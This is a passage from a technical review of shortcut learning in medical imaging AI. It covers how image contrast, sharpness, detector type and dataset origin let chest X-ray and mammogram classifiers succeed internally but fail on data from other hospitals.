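In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to check a dataset before training a disease classifier on it. Contrast and sharpness vary with the X-ray machine, the manufacturer's software and the technologist's settings. They call these properties "intrinsic shortcuts" because signs of disease also appear as contrast and spatial detail, which makes the shortcuts hard to separate from the disease. They trained networks, called shortcut detectives, to recognise a change in one of these properties instead of calculating a contrast or sharpness value for each image.

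They trained the contrast detectives in four steps:

1. They took 46,894 frontal images labelled as normal from the Boston collection, MIMIC-CXR.
2. They split the images at random into two equal halves and labelled one half positive and the other negative.
3. They adjusted the contrast of every image in the positive half.
4. They trained a network to tell the halves apart.

For the sharpness detectives, they adjusted sharpness in step 3 instead. They assigned each image to one of the two halves at random, so the adjustment was the only systematic difference between the halves.

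COVID-19 also changes the contrast of the lungs, so a detective that responded to the disease would raise false alarms. Zhang and colleagues therefore called a detective "certified" only if it passed two tests. The tests used 25,317 images from Henry Ford Health in Detroit. The COVID-positive and COVID-negative patients came from the same hospitals and the same months of 2020, and their labels came from laboratory results, so the team expected no difference in contrast or sharpness between the two classes.

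In one exam, the detective scored the unaltered images, and its AUROC for separating positive from negative patients had to be close to 0.5. In the other, the team adjusted the contrast or sharpness of either all the positive images, which should raise the AUROC to about 1, or all the negative ones, which should lower it to about 0. An AUROC of 0 also means perfect separation, but with the order reversed. The table gives the range across five network designs.

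| Henry Ford images | Sharpness detectives | Contrast detectives |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.49–0.56 | 0.47–0.49 |
| Positive images adjusted | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Negative images adjusted | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The architectures ranged from VGG-16 (2014) to ConvNeXt (2022), and all did about equally well. Very different networks can therefore easily detect differences in contrast and sharpness.

The exams are less strict than the word "certified" suggests. The paper sets no limit on how far from 0.5 a passing score can be. The DenseNet sharpness detective scored 0.56 on the unaltered images (confidence interval 0.56 to 0.57). Either COVID-19 itself slightly affects its output, or the positive and negative images at Henry Ford differ a little in sharpness, which could happen if staff used portable machines more often for patients with COVID-19. The exam with adjusted images used the same artificial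 adjustment as the training, so it shows that a detective works on images from another hospital, but not that it can detect every difference in contrast that real machines produce.

### Contrast and sharpness in COVID-19 collections

Zhang and colleagues then applied the DenseNet detectives to four collections of COVID-19 images. An AUROC far from 0.5 means the positive and negative images differ in the property the detective detects.

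| Collection | Origin | Sharpness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | Several public sources, merged | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| UW | University of Wisconsin hospitals | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BIMCV | 11 hospitals in Spain | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC | Several institutions | 0.45 | 0.53 |

The detectives were trained only on normal X-rays taken between 2011 and 2016, so their training included no images of COVID-19 patients. A network trained to detect COVID-19 had an AUROC of 0.78 on patients at Henry Ford, and the detectives separated the two classes of COVIDx better than that.

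Zhang and colleagues took both classes from BIMCV and found only a small difference in contrast and sharpness between them. This helps to explain the failure of DeGrave and colleagues' Dataset II, which paired positive images from BIMCV with negative images from PadChest.

The paper concludes that the UW, BIMCV and MIDRC collections have no such shortcuts, but "very weak shortcuts" would be more accurate. By the paper's own rule, a score that differs significantly from 0.5 indicates a shortcut, and the confidence intervals for contrast in BIMCV (0.55–0.57) and sharpness in MIDRC (0.45–0.46) both exclude 0.5.

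A collection from several hospitals can also contain a shortcut even when the score is near 0.5. Suppose the COVID-19 images are sharper than the negative ones at one hospital and softer by the same amount at another. The differences could cancel in the overall score, but a classifier that recognised the hospital could still use sharpness as a cue within each. Running the detectives on each hospital separately would reveal this. The detectives would also miss any cue they had not been trained on, such as noise or compression, although researchers could train more detectives in the same way.

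The team also tested 943 synthetic chest X-rays from RoentGen, an image generator trained on the Boston collection, against 1,000 real Boston images without findings. With real images as the positive class, the contrast detective had an AUROC of 0.05, meaning it gave the synthetic image the higher score in 95% of real-synthetic pairs. The synthetic images look convincing to people, but adding them to only one class of a training set may introduce a contrast shortcut.

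Finally, Zhang and colleagues trained one COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford images. The training sets were of similar size.

| Training data | Internal test | UW | BIMCV | MIDRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The classifier with the much lower internal score did far better on every external test. Its scores are also more believable. If about a third of COVID-19 patients have normal-looking X-rays, as in the earlier calculation, a classifier that relied only on signs in the lungs could reach an AUROC of about 0.82.

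These results show that contrast and sharpness could be detected in the COVIDx images and varied with the label, and that a classifier trained on COVIDx lost most of its accuracy on other data. They do not establish that contrast and sharpness caused the loss, because the positive and negative images in COVIDx came from different sources, and text, arrows and patient age could also have served as cues. Separating these explanations requires a training set in which only the processing differs between the classes.

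### A blur that matches the diagnosis

Jabbour and colleagues built such a training set. Their main data came from 1,296 patients who developed acute respiratory failure at one large hospital, and the task was to detect heart failure. At least two clinicians diagnosed each patient from their records and X-rays, so the labels did not depend on software that reads reports.

The team began with patient attributes. Networks trained to identify them reached AUROCs of 0.97 for pacemakers, 0.96 for sex, 0.91 for obesity and 0.72 for an age of 63 or over. To test whether a heart failure network would use such an attribute, the team selected training images in which the attribute and the diagnosis coincided completely. In the age-skewed set, for instance, all the patients with heart failure were 63 or older and all the others were younger. The test images came from the same hospital but showed no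 correlation between the attributes and heart failure.

The skew by sex reduced the AUROC for heart failure from 0.81 to 0.66. In the same experiment on two public datasets, with pneumonia as the diagnosis, the AUROC fell more, from 0.78 to 0.53 on MIMIC-CXR and from 0.82 to 0.63 on CheXpert. Skewing the data by pacemaker did not lower the AUROC, but so few patients had one that the estimate is very uncertain.

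In one run by Jabbour and colleagues with the data skewed by sex, the network mostly learned to recognise the patient's sex. Its heart failure scores separated women from men with an AUROC of 0.92, but separated patients with heart failure from the others with an AUROC of only 0.59.

Selecting images in this way changes which patients a network learns from, and that could affect accuracy for other reasons. Image processing avoids the problem because researchers can process the same images in two ways. Jabbour and colleagues blurred every image with a Gaussian filter, a common method of reducing noise that replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. A pixel at distance *d* has a weight proportional to

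exp(−*d*² / 2*s*²)

where *s*, the standard deviation, sets the strength of the blur. If *s* is in pixels, each pixel keeps about 84% of its own value at *s* = 0.4 and about 62% at *s* = 0.5.

In the skewed training set, all the images with heart failure had one value of *s* and all the rest had another. In the test set, the strength of the blur was unrelated to the diagnosis. The team used three pairs of values, which they called difficult, moderate and easy according to how well a network could identify the filter. The table compares the network's performance on that task with the AUROC for heart failure after different kinds of training.

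| | Difficult | Moderate | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the filter | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Heart failure: training data without skew | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Heart failure: skewed data, network pretrained on photographs | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Heart failure: skewed data, network also pretrained on chest X-rays | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

With the moderate and easy filters, the networks pretrained only on photographs did little better than chance at detecting heart failure, even though the training images contained the same signs of disease as before. The size of the loss is uncertain because the paper does not specify whether the network trained without skew had also been pretrained on chest X-rays. In a more cautious comparison, with the last row, the difficult filter did not reduce performance, while the moderate one reduced it by 0.18 and the easy one by 0.23. The paper's significance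 tests likewise found a loss for the moderate and easy filters but not for the difficult one.

The experiment shows that networks can classify images by a processing difference instead of by signs of disease. The training images, including their markers and positioning, stayed the same, so they cannot explain the loss of accuracy. Differences between hospitals cannot explain it either, because the test images came from the same hospital as the training images. An external test could not rule out those differences, so this evidence is stronger in that respect.

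The design was also extreme because the filter matched the diagnosis in every training image. The correlation is weaker when hospitals supply images of both diseased and healthy patients. The experiment therefore shows that a processing shortcut can ruin a classifier, but not how much such shortcuts contribute to the accuracy lost when a classifier moves between real hospitals.

The paper's listed filter strengths are also puzzling. It gives *s* as 0.3 and 0.4 for the difficult pair, 0.1 and 0.2 for the moderate pair, and 0.4 and 0.5 for the easy pair. If these values are in pixels, a pixel keeps more than 99.99% of its own value at both 0.1 and 0.2, so the moderate pair should be the hardest to tell apart. The paper may use another unit, or the list may contain an error. The measured AUROCs for identifying the filter are a better guide to difficulty than the listed strengths.

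### Retraining only the last layer

Jabbour and colleagues tested a remedy based on transfer learning, which reuses what a network learned from one task for another. They reasoned that because pneumonia and heart failure share some signs, such as fluid in the lungs, a network could learn useful features from pneumonia labels even if the heart failure labels were skewed.

They pretrained a DenseNet-121 on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, then trained it to detect pneumonia in the hospital's own patients, using data in which pneumonia was uncorrelated with the filter. Next they froze every layer except the last, which combines 1,024 features into a single score, and trained that layer on the skewed heart failure data. The last layer can reweight existing features, but it cannot create a new one that responds to the blur.

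| Training on the skewed heart failure data | Difficult | Moderate | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, pretrained on chest X-rays | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Last layer only, pretrained on chest X-rays | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Last layer only, pretrained on chest X-rays and then on pneumonia | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

For the moderate and easy filters, the full remedy raised the AUROC by 0.10 compared with retraining the whole pretrained network, recovering roughly half of the loss. The frozen features evidently still carried some information about the blur that the last layer could use. Performance generally fell when the team let more layers change.

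The remedy also helped when the data were skewed by patient attributes. With data skewed by age, a network pretrained only on photographs had an AUROC of 0.66, and the remedy raised it to 0.84. With data skewed by sex, the remedy raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.73. However, the heart failure scores still separated women from men with an AUROC of 0.84, so the network still relied heavily on sex.

Training one network on both diagnoses at once was less reliable. The network reached 0.84, 0.69 and 0.58 with the difficult, moderate and easy filters. Joint training does not prevent a network from learning some features for pneumonia and a separate shortcut for heart failure.

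A second diagnosis that is not correlated with the filter may be hard to find, so Jabbour and colleagues varied the correlation between pneumonia and the filter from −1 to 1. A weak correlation did little harm, but with a strong one, the moderate and easy filters reduced performance almost to the level of ordinary training. This limits the remedy in datasets merged from several hospitals. A hospital with sicker patients may have higher rates of many diseases, so pneumonia and heart failure would both correlate with that hospital's image processing, and learning from one would not protect the other from the shortcut.

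### Detector type and view

Real X-ray machines produce images that differ in more than blur. Griner, one of Zhang's co-workers, tested some of these differences in the dissertation *The Development and Optimization of a Deep-Learning Strategy for COVID-19 Classification* (2023) by selecting images according to attributes in their DICOM headers. Each training set had 1,500 COVID-positive images with one value of an attribute and 1,500 COVID-negative images with another value. The internal test set had the same skew, while the external test set came from another collection without it.

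| Attribute that matched the diagnosis | Internal AUROC | External AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.781 | 0.765 |
| Age (over 70 or under 50) | 0.983 | 0.499 |
| Sex | 0.992 | 0.557 |
| Race (white or Black) | 0.933 | 0.641 |
| View (AP or PA) | 0.991 | 0.532 |
| Type of detector | 0.951 | 0.673 |

The last row, detector type, is the closest to a processing shortcut. Of the two types, digital radiography converts X-rays directly into an electronic signal, while computed radiography stores them on a plate that a scanner reads afterwards. When detector type matched the diagnosis, the internal score was 0.170 higher than the unskewed classifier's and the external score was 0.092 lower. These changes are good evidence that the network relied on the difference between detectors and lost accuracy when detector type no longer predicted the diagnosis.

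This does not isolate contrast or sharpness, because hospitals may use different detectors for different patients. The classifiers also used different training and test collections. For example, the detector classifier was trained on BIMCV and tested externally on MIDRC, while the unskewed one was trained on Henry Ford images and tested externally on BIMCV. Small differences between rows are therefore weak evidence of which attribute makes the most damaging shortcut.

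Griner also found signs that networks represent contrast prominently without being trained to detect it. He used a program to search six COVID-19 datasets for images with unusual features. The program mostly selected X-rays with implants, medical devices or unusual orientations when it used features from a network trained on everyday photographs. It selected images mainly for their contrast when the features came from a network trained on NIH chest X-rays. This shows that the features contain information about contrast, but not that a disease classifier uses that information.

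### Window settings and patient race

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) reports that networks, like the race classifier in Griner's table, can predict a patient's race from X-rays. They predict it well, including on datasets that supplied no training images. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and image networks still scored between 0.92 and 0.99 within groups of patients with similar body-mass index, so differences in build cannot explain most of the networks' performance.

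Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, tested whether technical settings contribute to a model's ability to predict a patient's race. The study simulated changes in window width and field of view on images from two public chest X-ray datasets. Halving the window width raises contrast by doubling the brightness difference between any two pixels that remain inside the window. Field of view is the part of the body that an image covers, and cropping the edges and enlarging the rest simulates a narrower one. Because the patient stays the same, any change in the predicted race must come from the setting.

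The settings influenced the predictions. Lotter attributes this partly to the original clinical data, in which technical differences between images correlated with the patients' race. As with the portable machines described earlier, such a correlation can create a shortcut even when no datasets are merged, and an internal test does not reveal it.

Lotter also studied underdiagnosis, which *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) defines as falsely classifying a patient as healthy. This error can leave a patient untreated, and earlier work had found that classifiers made it more often for some groups than for others. Lotter recalibrated the classifier's scores to compensate for the technical differences, without using the patients' race, and the gap between groups shrank.

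Suppose, for example, that a classifier misses 10% of diseased patients with high-contrast images and 30% of those with low-contrast images, regardless of race. Suppose also that racial groups differ only in how often their images have low contrast.

| | Diseased patients with low-contrast images | Missed with one threshold | Missed with a threshold for each image type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 20% | 14% | 10% |
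| Group 2 | 60% | 22% | 10% |

With a single threshold, the classifier misses more disease in Group 2, even though it treats patients with the same kind of image alike. If the threshold for low-contrast images is lowered until the classifier misses only 10% of disease in them, the gap disappears. However, this also produces more false alarms on low-contrast images, which are more common in Group 2.

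The classifier in this example can produce unequal errors without recognising race. Lotter's simulations show that technical settings affect how networks predict race, and the recalibration suggests that differences in these settings also contribute to missed disease. Neither result proves that a disease classifier identifies a patient's race and uses it to make a diagnosis. The results also do not measure a loss of accuracy at a new hospital, since the gap in errors exists within the original datasets.

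*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) used five public chest X-ray datasets from several countries to study a large model trained on images and text. The model underdiagnosed women, younger patients and Black patients more often than others, and these gaps were larger than those of radiologists. It also encoded far more information about race than radiologists could extract from the images. However, differences between the groups in window settings, view or disease severity could produce the unequal errors even if the model did not use race.

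## Identifying the dataset an image comes from

A source classifier is trained to identify where an image comes from instead of which disease it shows. Its accuracy indicates how much information about the source the images contain. Computer vision researchers first ran this test on everyday photographs. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 collections. It picked the right collection for 39% of new images, where guessing would give 8%. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with modern networks and three huge collections of web images. Their network was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 45.4% for 20 machine learning researchers with unlimited time to browse the training images. As a control, they divided one collection at random into three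 parts. Networks could memorise which training image belonged to which part, but did no better than chance on new images. High accuracy on new images therefore means that the collections differ systematically.

### Four X-ray datasets in a common format

Collections of photographs differ in their subjects. For example, Torralba and Efros found that one collection favoured racing cars and another favoured cars seen from the side. Frontal chest X-rays all show the same part of the body, but networks can still identify their source. The 2018 hospital classifier almost always identified NIH and Mount Sinai images correctly, and Rafferty and Rajan report near-perfect results for CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest.

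Dack and Dai used the same four datasets to study which properties of an image reveal its source. They sampled 100,000 frontal images from each, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. They converted all the images to one format and size, then split them by patient so no patient appeared in both the training and test data. Finally, they shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels and standardised its pixel values (z-scoring).

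They made four versions of the images with a segmentation program, which outlines the organs in an X-ray:

- **Cropped images** show the smallest rectangle that contains both lungs. Black squares cover the top corners, where side markers and text often appear.
- **Lung and heart images** keep the original pixels of the lungs, heart and nearby large vessels and make everything else black.
- **Organ maps** show which of 14 structures each pixel belongs to and contain none of the original pixel values.
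- **Contour images** show only the outlines of those structures, as white lines one pixel wide.

They trained three networks on each version: AlexNet (2012), ResNet50 (a deeper convolutional network from 2015), and a vision transformer (a newer design that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate). The table shows the F1 score as a percentage, averaged over the four datasets.

| Image version | AlexNet | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
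|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped | 97.8 | 99.3 | 95.4 |
| Lungs and heart | 95.5 | 99.0 | 91.6 |
| Organ maps | 85.5 | 86.6 | 68.4 |
| Contours | 86.3 | 88.6 | 61.3 |

ResNet50 misclassified fewer than one in 100 of the cropped images. Its score stayed above 99 with larger black squares, 50 or 70 pixels wide, so it could identify the dataset without the markers in the corners.

The lung and heart images also show the outlines of the organs, because everything around them is black. Outlines alone gave a score of 88.6, and adding the pixels inside them raised it to 99.0, so the tissue itself also contains a lot of information about the source.

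### What z-scoring removes

Z-scoring subtracts an image's mean pixel value μ from every pixel and divides by the standard deviation σ:

*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ

Suppose one hospital's software multiplies every pixel value by a positive number *a* and adds *b*. The mean becomes *a*μ + *b* and the standard deviation *a*σ, so the new score is

(*ax* + *b* − *a*μ − *b*) / *a*σ = (*x* − μ) / σ

Z-scoring cancels any difference in overall brightness, and any difference in contrast that stretches all grey levels equally. It cannot cancel a change that stretches some grey levels more than others, such as histogram equalisation or a window that clips the darkest and brightest values.

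The ten-pixel image used earlier to compare linear rescaling, windowing and equalisation illustrates the difference. After z-scoring, three of its pixels have these values:

| Pixel | Linear | Windowed | Equalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkest lung pixel | −0.63 | −0.99 | −0.94 |
| Lung with a faint shadow | −0.48 | −0.73 | −0.22 |
| Darkest heart pixel | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

In brightness, the shadow is still close to the darkest lung pixel in the linear version and still about midway between lung and heart in the equalised version. A network can learn such differences, and they exist between the real datasets because the MIMIC-CXR images were equalised and the ChestX-ray14 images were windowed.

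Dack and Dai expected the task to be difficult, because the overall distribution of pixel values looked similar in all four datasets once the images were the same size. But overall distributions can match even if individual images are easy to tell apart. Suppose every image in one dataset uses all grey levels equally, while in another, half the images use only the darker grey levels and half use only the brighter ones. The two datasets could have identical overall distributions, yet a single image would be enough to identify its dataset.

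### Shuffled, shrunken and altered images

To narrow down the cues, Dack and Dai altered the images further and measured how well ResNet50 could still identify the source. They evidently retrained the network for each alteration, because one trained on intact images could hardly identify the source of images with shuffled pixels. The scores therefore show how much information about the source remains in the altered images, not which cues the original network used.

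| Alteration | What it removes | What remains | F1, cropped | F1, lungs and heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Everything in that version | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| Shuffled patches | Position and overall shape of the organs | Texture and edges within each patch, histogram | 97.8 | 96.1 |
| Shuffled pixels | All spatial arrangement | Histogram | 62.5 | 57.8 |
| Reduced to 64 by 64 | Fine detail | Broad pattern of light and dark | 97.4 | Not reported |
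| Reduced to 32 by 32 | Nearly all texture | Coarse pattern of light and dark | 93.7 | Not reported |

Shuffling each image's pixels in a different random order preserves only the histogram. The score of 62.5 is still far above the chance level of 25, so the histogram contains considerable information about the source even after z-scoring. The score may understate how much, because ResNet50 relies on patterns among neighbouring pixels and shuffled images have none. A classifier designed for histograms might do better. In the lung and heart images, the histogram also includes the number of black pixels, which depends on the size of the organs.

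The score is 35 points higher for shuffled patches than for shuffled pixels. Since both versions have the same histogram, the gain must come from how pixels are arranged within each patch. This could be texture, such as noise or the sharpness of edges. It could also be anatomy, because a large enough patch might contain a length of rib or part of the heart's border. Dack and Dai do not give the patch size, so their result cannot separate the effect of texture from that of anatomy.

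Shrinking the images tests whether identifying their dataset requires fine texture. Going from 224 to 32 pixels across replaces every 49 pixels with one. This largely removes noise, fine sharpness and traces of JPEG compression, but the lungs are still dark, the heart is still pale, and the contrast between them still depends on the image processing. The score at this size is 93.7, so most images can be identified without fine texture. Accuracy on Liu and He's photographs fell more, from 84.7% to 68.4%, but the two tasks differ in the number of sources and in how easy they were before shrinking.

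A classifier can therefore identify the source dataset from several properties of an image, and removing one leaves others. It can still do so when images are reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes fine texture, and when patches are shuffled, which removes the position of the organs. The histogram alone gives some information about the source, but not enough for a high score.

Dack and Dai also tested whether random alterations during training would make the source harder to identify. They used 13 kinds, including changes in contrast, blurring, sharpening and added noise. The score on cropped images fell only to 98.3. Adding MixUp, which blends pairs of training images, lowered it to 96.0. They interpret the small drops as further evidence that intensity and texture reveal the source.

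The settings in Dack and Dai's supplement make this test less convincing. Several of the brightness and contrast changes are small, with factors of 0.1, and four of the 13 alterations are linear. Z-scoring would have cancelled those four completely if it came afterwards, as the described order of steps suggests. The paper also compares a mild setting, where each alteration has a 20% chance of occurring, with a stronger one at 50%. But the supplement lists 20% only for added noise and fixes nearly all the others at 50%, which would explain why the two scores were almost identical, at 98.30 and 98.29.

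This test also has a more general problem, because random alterations make it harder for a network to memorise individual images and so can help it learn what images from the same source have in common. In Liu and He's experiment with 10,000 training images per collection, such alterations raised accuracy from 43.2% to 72.4%.

### Intensity and texture, or anatomy

Dack and Dai conclude that pixel intensity and texture drive the differences between the datasets, and that anatomical structure is largely irrelevant. The claim about intensity and texture is well supported, since patches in random order still gave a score of 97.8. But the claim about anatomy conflicts with their own results, because contours gave a score of 88.6 even though they contain no pixel intensities or tissue texture.

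They attribute the contour result to differences in how much of the image each structure covers. The table shows the mean share of the image area covered by each of the four classes that differed most.

| | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 39.9% | 34.6% | 35.7% | 30.0% |
| Left lung | 12.2% | 13.4% | 13.6% | 16.8% |
| Right lung | 13.5% | 13.4% | 13.2% | 16.3% |
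| Diaphragm region | 16.2% | 19.2% | 18.2% | 17.7% |

PadChest stands out on these four area shares, but MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14 are very similar. If the shares are normally distributed with the published means and standard deviations, none of them would separate these two datasets with an AUROC above about 0.54. ResNet50 nevertheless reached F1 scores of 85 and 87 for the two datasets when classifying contours, so it must have used information beyond the individual areas, such as the shape or position of the organs.

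Such differences in contours can come from how the images were taken and processed, not only from the patients' anatomy. The AP view, which makes the heart look larger, was far more common in DeGrave and colleagues' ChestX-ray14 images than in their PadChest images. Hospitals also differ in how they position patients and how tightly they frame the chest. Resizing a rectangular image into a square makes the organs narrower or shorter. The contours could also reflect image processing if the segmentation program drew the edge of the heart slightly differently in high-contrast images than in low-contrast ones.

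PadChest may be distinctive partly because Dack and Dai used the TorchXRayVision copy. If converting the images for that copy included a central crop, it would have removed the edges and made the lungs fill more of the image, which matches the pattern in the table. PadChest also had the highest F1 score on contours, at 93.9. Comparing the copy with images made directly from the original files would show whether the hospital or the conversion was responsible.

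The datasets also had different compression histories, because the MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert images were already JPEGs before Dack and Dai converted them. A network that could detect only this difference and the special conversion of PadChest would identify every PadChest and ChestX-ray14 image but would have to guess between MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, so it would be right 75% of the time. ResNet50 had an F1 score of at least 98.8 for every dataset on cropped images, so these two flaws in the preparation cannot alone explain the result, though they may have made the task easier.

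Histogram equalisation is a plausible cue for separating MIMIC-CXR from the other datasets, because z-scoring cannot undo it. Cropping to the area around the lungs would weaken the cue somewhat, since equalisation evens out the histogram of the whole image, not that of the cropped area. Scores for each dataset with shuffled pixels would help test this, but Dack and Dai report only the average.

A classifier could also use signs of disease to identify the source. Pleural effusion, for instance, is far more common in CheXpert than in PadChest. But at the prevalences given earlier, knowing exactly which patients had an effusion would separate these two datasets with an AUROC of only 0.67. Other findings, tubes and implants would add to this, though probably not enough to reach an F1 score of 99. Matching the datasets by disease and view before training the source classifier would show how much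 these differences contribute.

The experiment is strong evidence that an image's source dataset can still be identified after common attempts at standardisation. It shows only roughly how much image processing contributes to the differences that identify the source, and it did not test whether a disease classifier would use those differences.

### Source information in foundation models

Many researchers now start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a big collection of images, instead of training a whole network for each disease. They leave the model unchanged and use it to convert each X-ray into an embedding, a list of typically several hundred to 1,500 numbers. They then fit a simple classifier to those numbers. If the embedding contains information about which dataset the X-ray came from, the classifier can use it.

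Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, tested whether the manufacturer of the X-ray machine or the institution could be predicted from the embeddings of 18 public models. They used 20,000 X-rays of 13,721 patients from ReXGradient-160K, an American collection from 79 sites that records each machine's manufacturer. For each model, they trained linear classifiers, which use a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, on 70% of the patients and tested them on the rest.

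Some manufacturers and institutions supplied far more images than others, so the fair baseline is a classifier that always gives the most common answer.

| | Possible answers | Most common answer | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 15 | 31.9% | 85.7% |
| Institution | 37 | 20.3% | 46.6% |

The classifier made 79% fewer errors than the baseline when identifying manufacturers and 33% fewer when identifying institutions. Institutions may be harder to identify because there are more of them, some supplied few training images, and several may use the same machines.

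These models had not been trained to recognise X-ray machines, and most had been developed for microscope slides or everyday photographs rather than X-rays. Liu and He found something similar with photographs. A linear classifier identified which collection a photograph came from with 76.2% accuracy, using features from a network that had learned from other images without labels.

All the X-rays came from a single published collection, so the differences are less likely to result from separate research groups converting their own datasets, as they may in Dack and Dai's experiment. But patients from the same institution appeared in both the training and the test data, so the classifier could have predicted the manufacturer from an institution's patients or how they were positioned, rather than from the machine itself. Testing on institutions that supplied no training data would rule this out.

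Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also tried replacing each embedding with a list of its similarities to 1,024 reference X-rays from Boston. This reduced accuracy to 63.1% for manufacturers and 28.3% for institutions. Both figures are still above the baseline, so some of the information remained.

In another experiment, they compared how different models group X-rays. For each of 2,500 images from six datasets, they found the ten images each model treated as most similar, then counted how many of the ten any two models shared. The image's dataset explained 48% of the variation in this count, the view 36% and the 14 disease findings 10%. Some of the same variation is included in more than one of these percentages, because datasets differ in their views and diseases. After accounting for the other factors, the dataset explained a further 14% and the findings less than 1%.

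This is indirect evidence about the source, because it measures how much the models agree, not what they agree on. The overlap also did not differ significantly between images from one manufacturer and from several. The manufacturer can therefore be easy to identify from an embedding without determining which images are similar in both models' embeddings.

### The same kind of signature in mammograms

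*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on breast X-rays and then examines the effect of combining datasets. The main dataset came from a screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada. According to the paper, only 149 of 5,997 examinations counted as suspicious, which it lists as a prevalence of 1.29%, although those counts give 2.48%. The other two datasets were CMMD, from China, and CBIS-DDSM, made up of scanned film. Both contain biopsied abnormalities and no normal screening examinations.

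The researchers processed all the images the same way. They applied the display settings stored with each image, rescaled its pixel values using their minimum and maximum, removed the background and any labels, and flipped images so that every breast faced the same way. They then fitted a linear classifier to the features of Mammo-CLIP, a network pretrained on mammograms, without changing the network itself.

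The classifier identified the dataset with an average AUROC of 0.9998. Film grain may make the scanned images easy to recognise, but it cannot explain why the classifier could also separate the two digital datasets. Rescaling from lowest to highest value is linear, so, like z-scoring, it does not remove differences in the shape of the contrast curve. Disease differed greatly between the datasets, but it is an unlikely explanation because the same features detected suspicious screening examinations with an AUROC of only 0.737.

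Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues then added abnormal images from the other datasets to the training data, while all the normal images still came from the Canadian programme. On the programme's own test images, the AUROC fell from 0.737 to 0.644 with CMMD added, 0.640 with CBIS-DDSM and 0.620 with both. They suggest that the added images pushed the classifier towards recognising the source instead of the disease. This was possible because every training image from outside the programme was abnormal.

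Their other results do not fit that explanation well. They also tested the classifier trained with CMMD on a mixed set, with normal images from Canada and abnormal images from both sources. A classifier that relied on the source should do very well on this set, but the measured AUROC was 0.653. If half of the abnormal images came from CMMD and the classifier ranked all of them above the normal ones, its AUROC would be about 0.82, even if it did no better than before on the rest.

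The makeup of the training batches offers another explanation. Every batch of 80 images contained 20 abnormal ones, and each outside dataset had more than ten times as many abnormal cases as the screening programme. Most of the 20 were therefore probably obvious abnormalities from the outside datasets, so the classifier saw few of the subtle ones it had to find in the screening test. That could lower its accuracy even if it did not rely on the source of an image, although the source was almost perfectly identifiable from the same features.

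## Training on one public dataset and testing on the others

Rafferty and Rajan trained a source classifier and 28 disease classifiers on the same four public datasets. The source classifier made almost no mistakes, while most of the disease classifiers did far worse on images from other datasets. From these results, they argue that networks exploit traces of a dataset's processing, so their scores are high on internal tests but fall sharply on other datasets. Other researchers found much smaller losses when they tested networks on the same datasets, which makes that explanation harder to accept.

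### Seven network designs and six categories

The four datasets were MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest. Rafferty and Rajan kept only images taken from the back (PA), because view is a known source of differences between datasets. With a radiologist's guidance, they mapped the datasets' labels to six shared categories: pneumonia, pneumothorax, pleural effusion, cardiomegaly, lung cancer and "no finding". Some of these categories match the original labels only roughly. For example, "lung cancer" covers every lung lesion in two datasets and every mass or nodule in the other two, and many of these are benign.

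They trained seven network designs on each dataset and tested every network on all four, which gave 28 internal and 84 external results. The table shows the results, averaged over the six categories, for a DenseNet-161 (a larger version of DenseNet-121) trained on MIMIC-CXR.

| Test images | AUROC | AUPRC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (internal) | 0.879 | 0.670 | 0.744 | 0.784 |
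| CheXpert | 0.501 | 0.163 | 0.936 | 0.250 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.478 | 0.157 | 0.950 | 0.327 |
| PadChest | 0.490 | 0.172 | 0.960 | 0.221 |

All three external AUROCs and the AUPRCs are at about chance level. For the AUPRC, chance level is the average prevalence, which is 1/6, or 0.167, if every image belongs to exactly one of six categories. This is a good approximation because the category counts mostly add up to the number of images.

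Rafferty and Rajan found that AUPRC generally fell more than AUROC, and inferred that the change of dataset harmed calibration and the detection of positive cases more than it harmed ranking. But both measures depend only on how a network ranks the images, so neither measures calibration. AUPRC can also fall further before reaching chance, which is 0.167 here, compared with 0.5 for AUROC. The DenseNet-161 in the table lost its whole advantage over chance on both measures.

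Some combinations did better. All seven networks trained on PadChest had an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.83 on ChestX-ray14, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 on PadChest itself. But no network trained on another dataset scored above 0.65 on CheXpert. Twelve of the 84 external AUROCs were below 0.5, but the lowest was 0.475, and averages this close to 0.5 most likely reflect chance performance plus noise.

### Thresholds that flag almost every image

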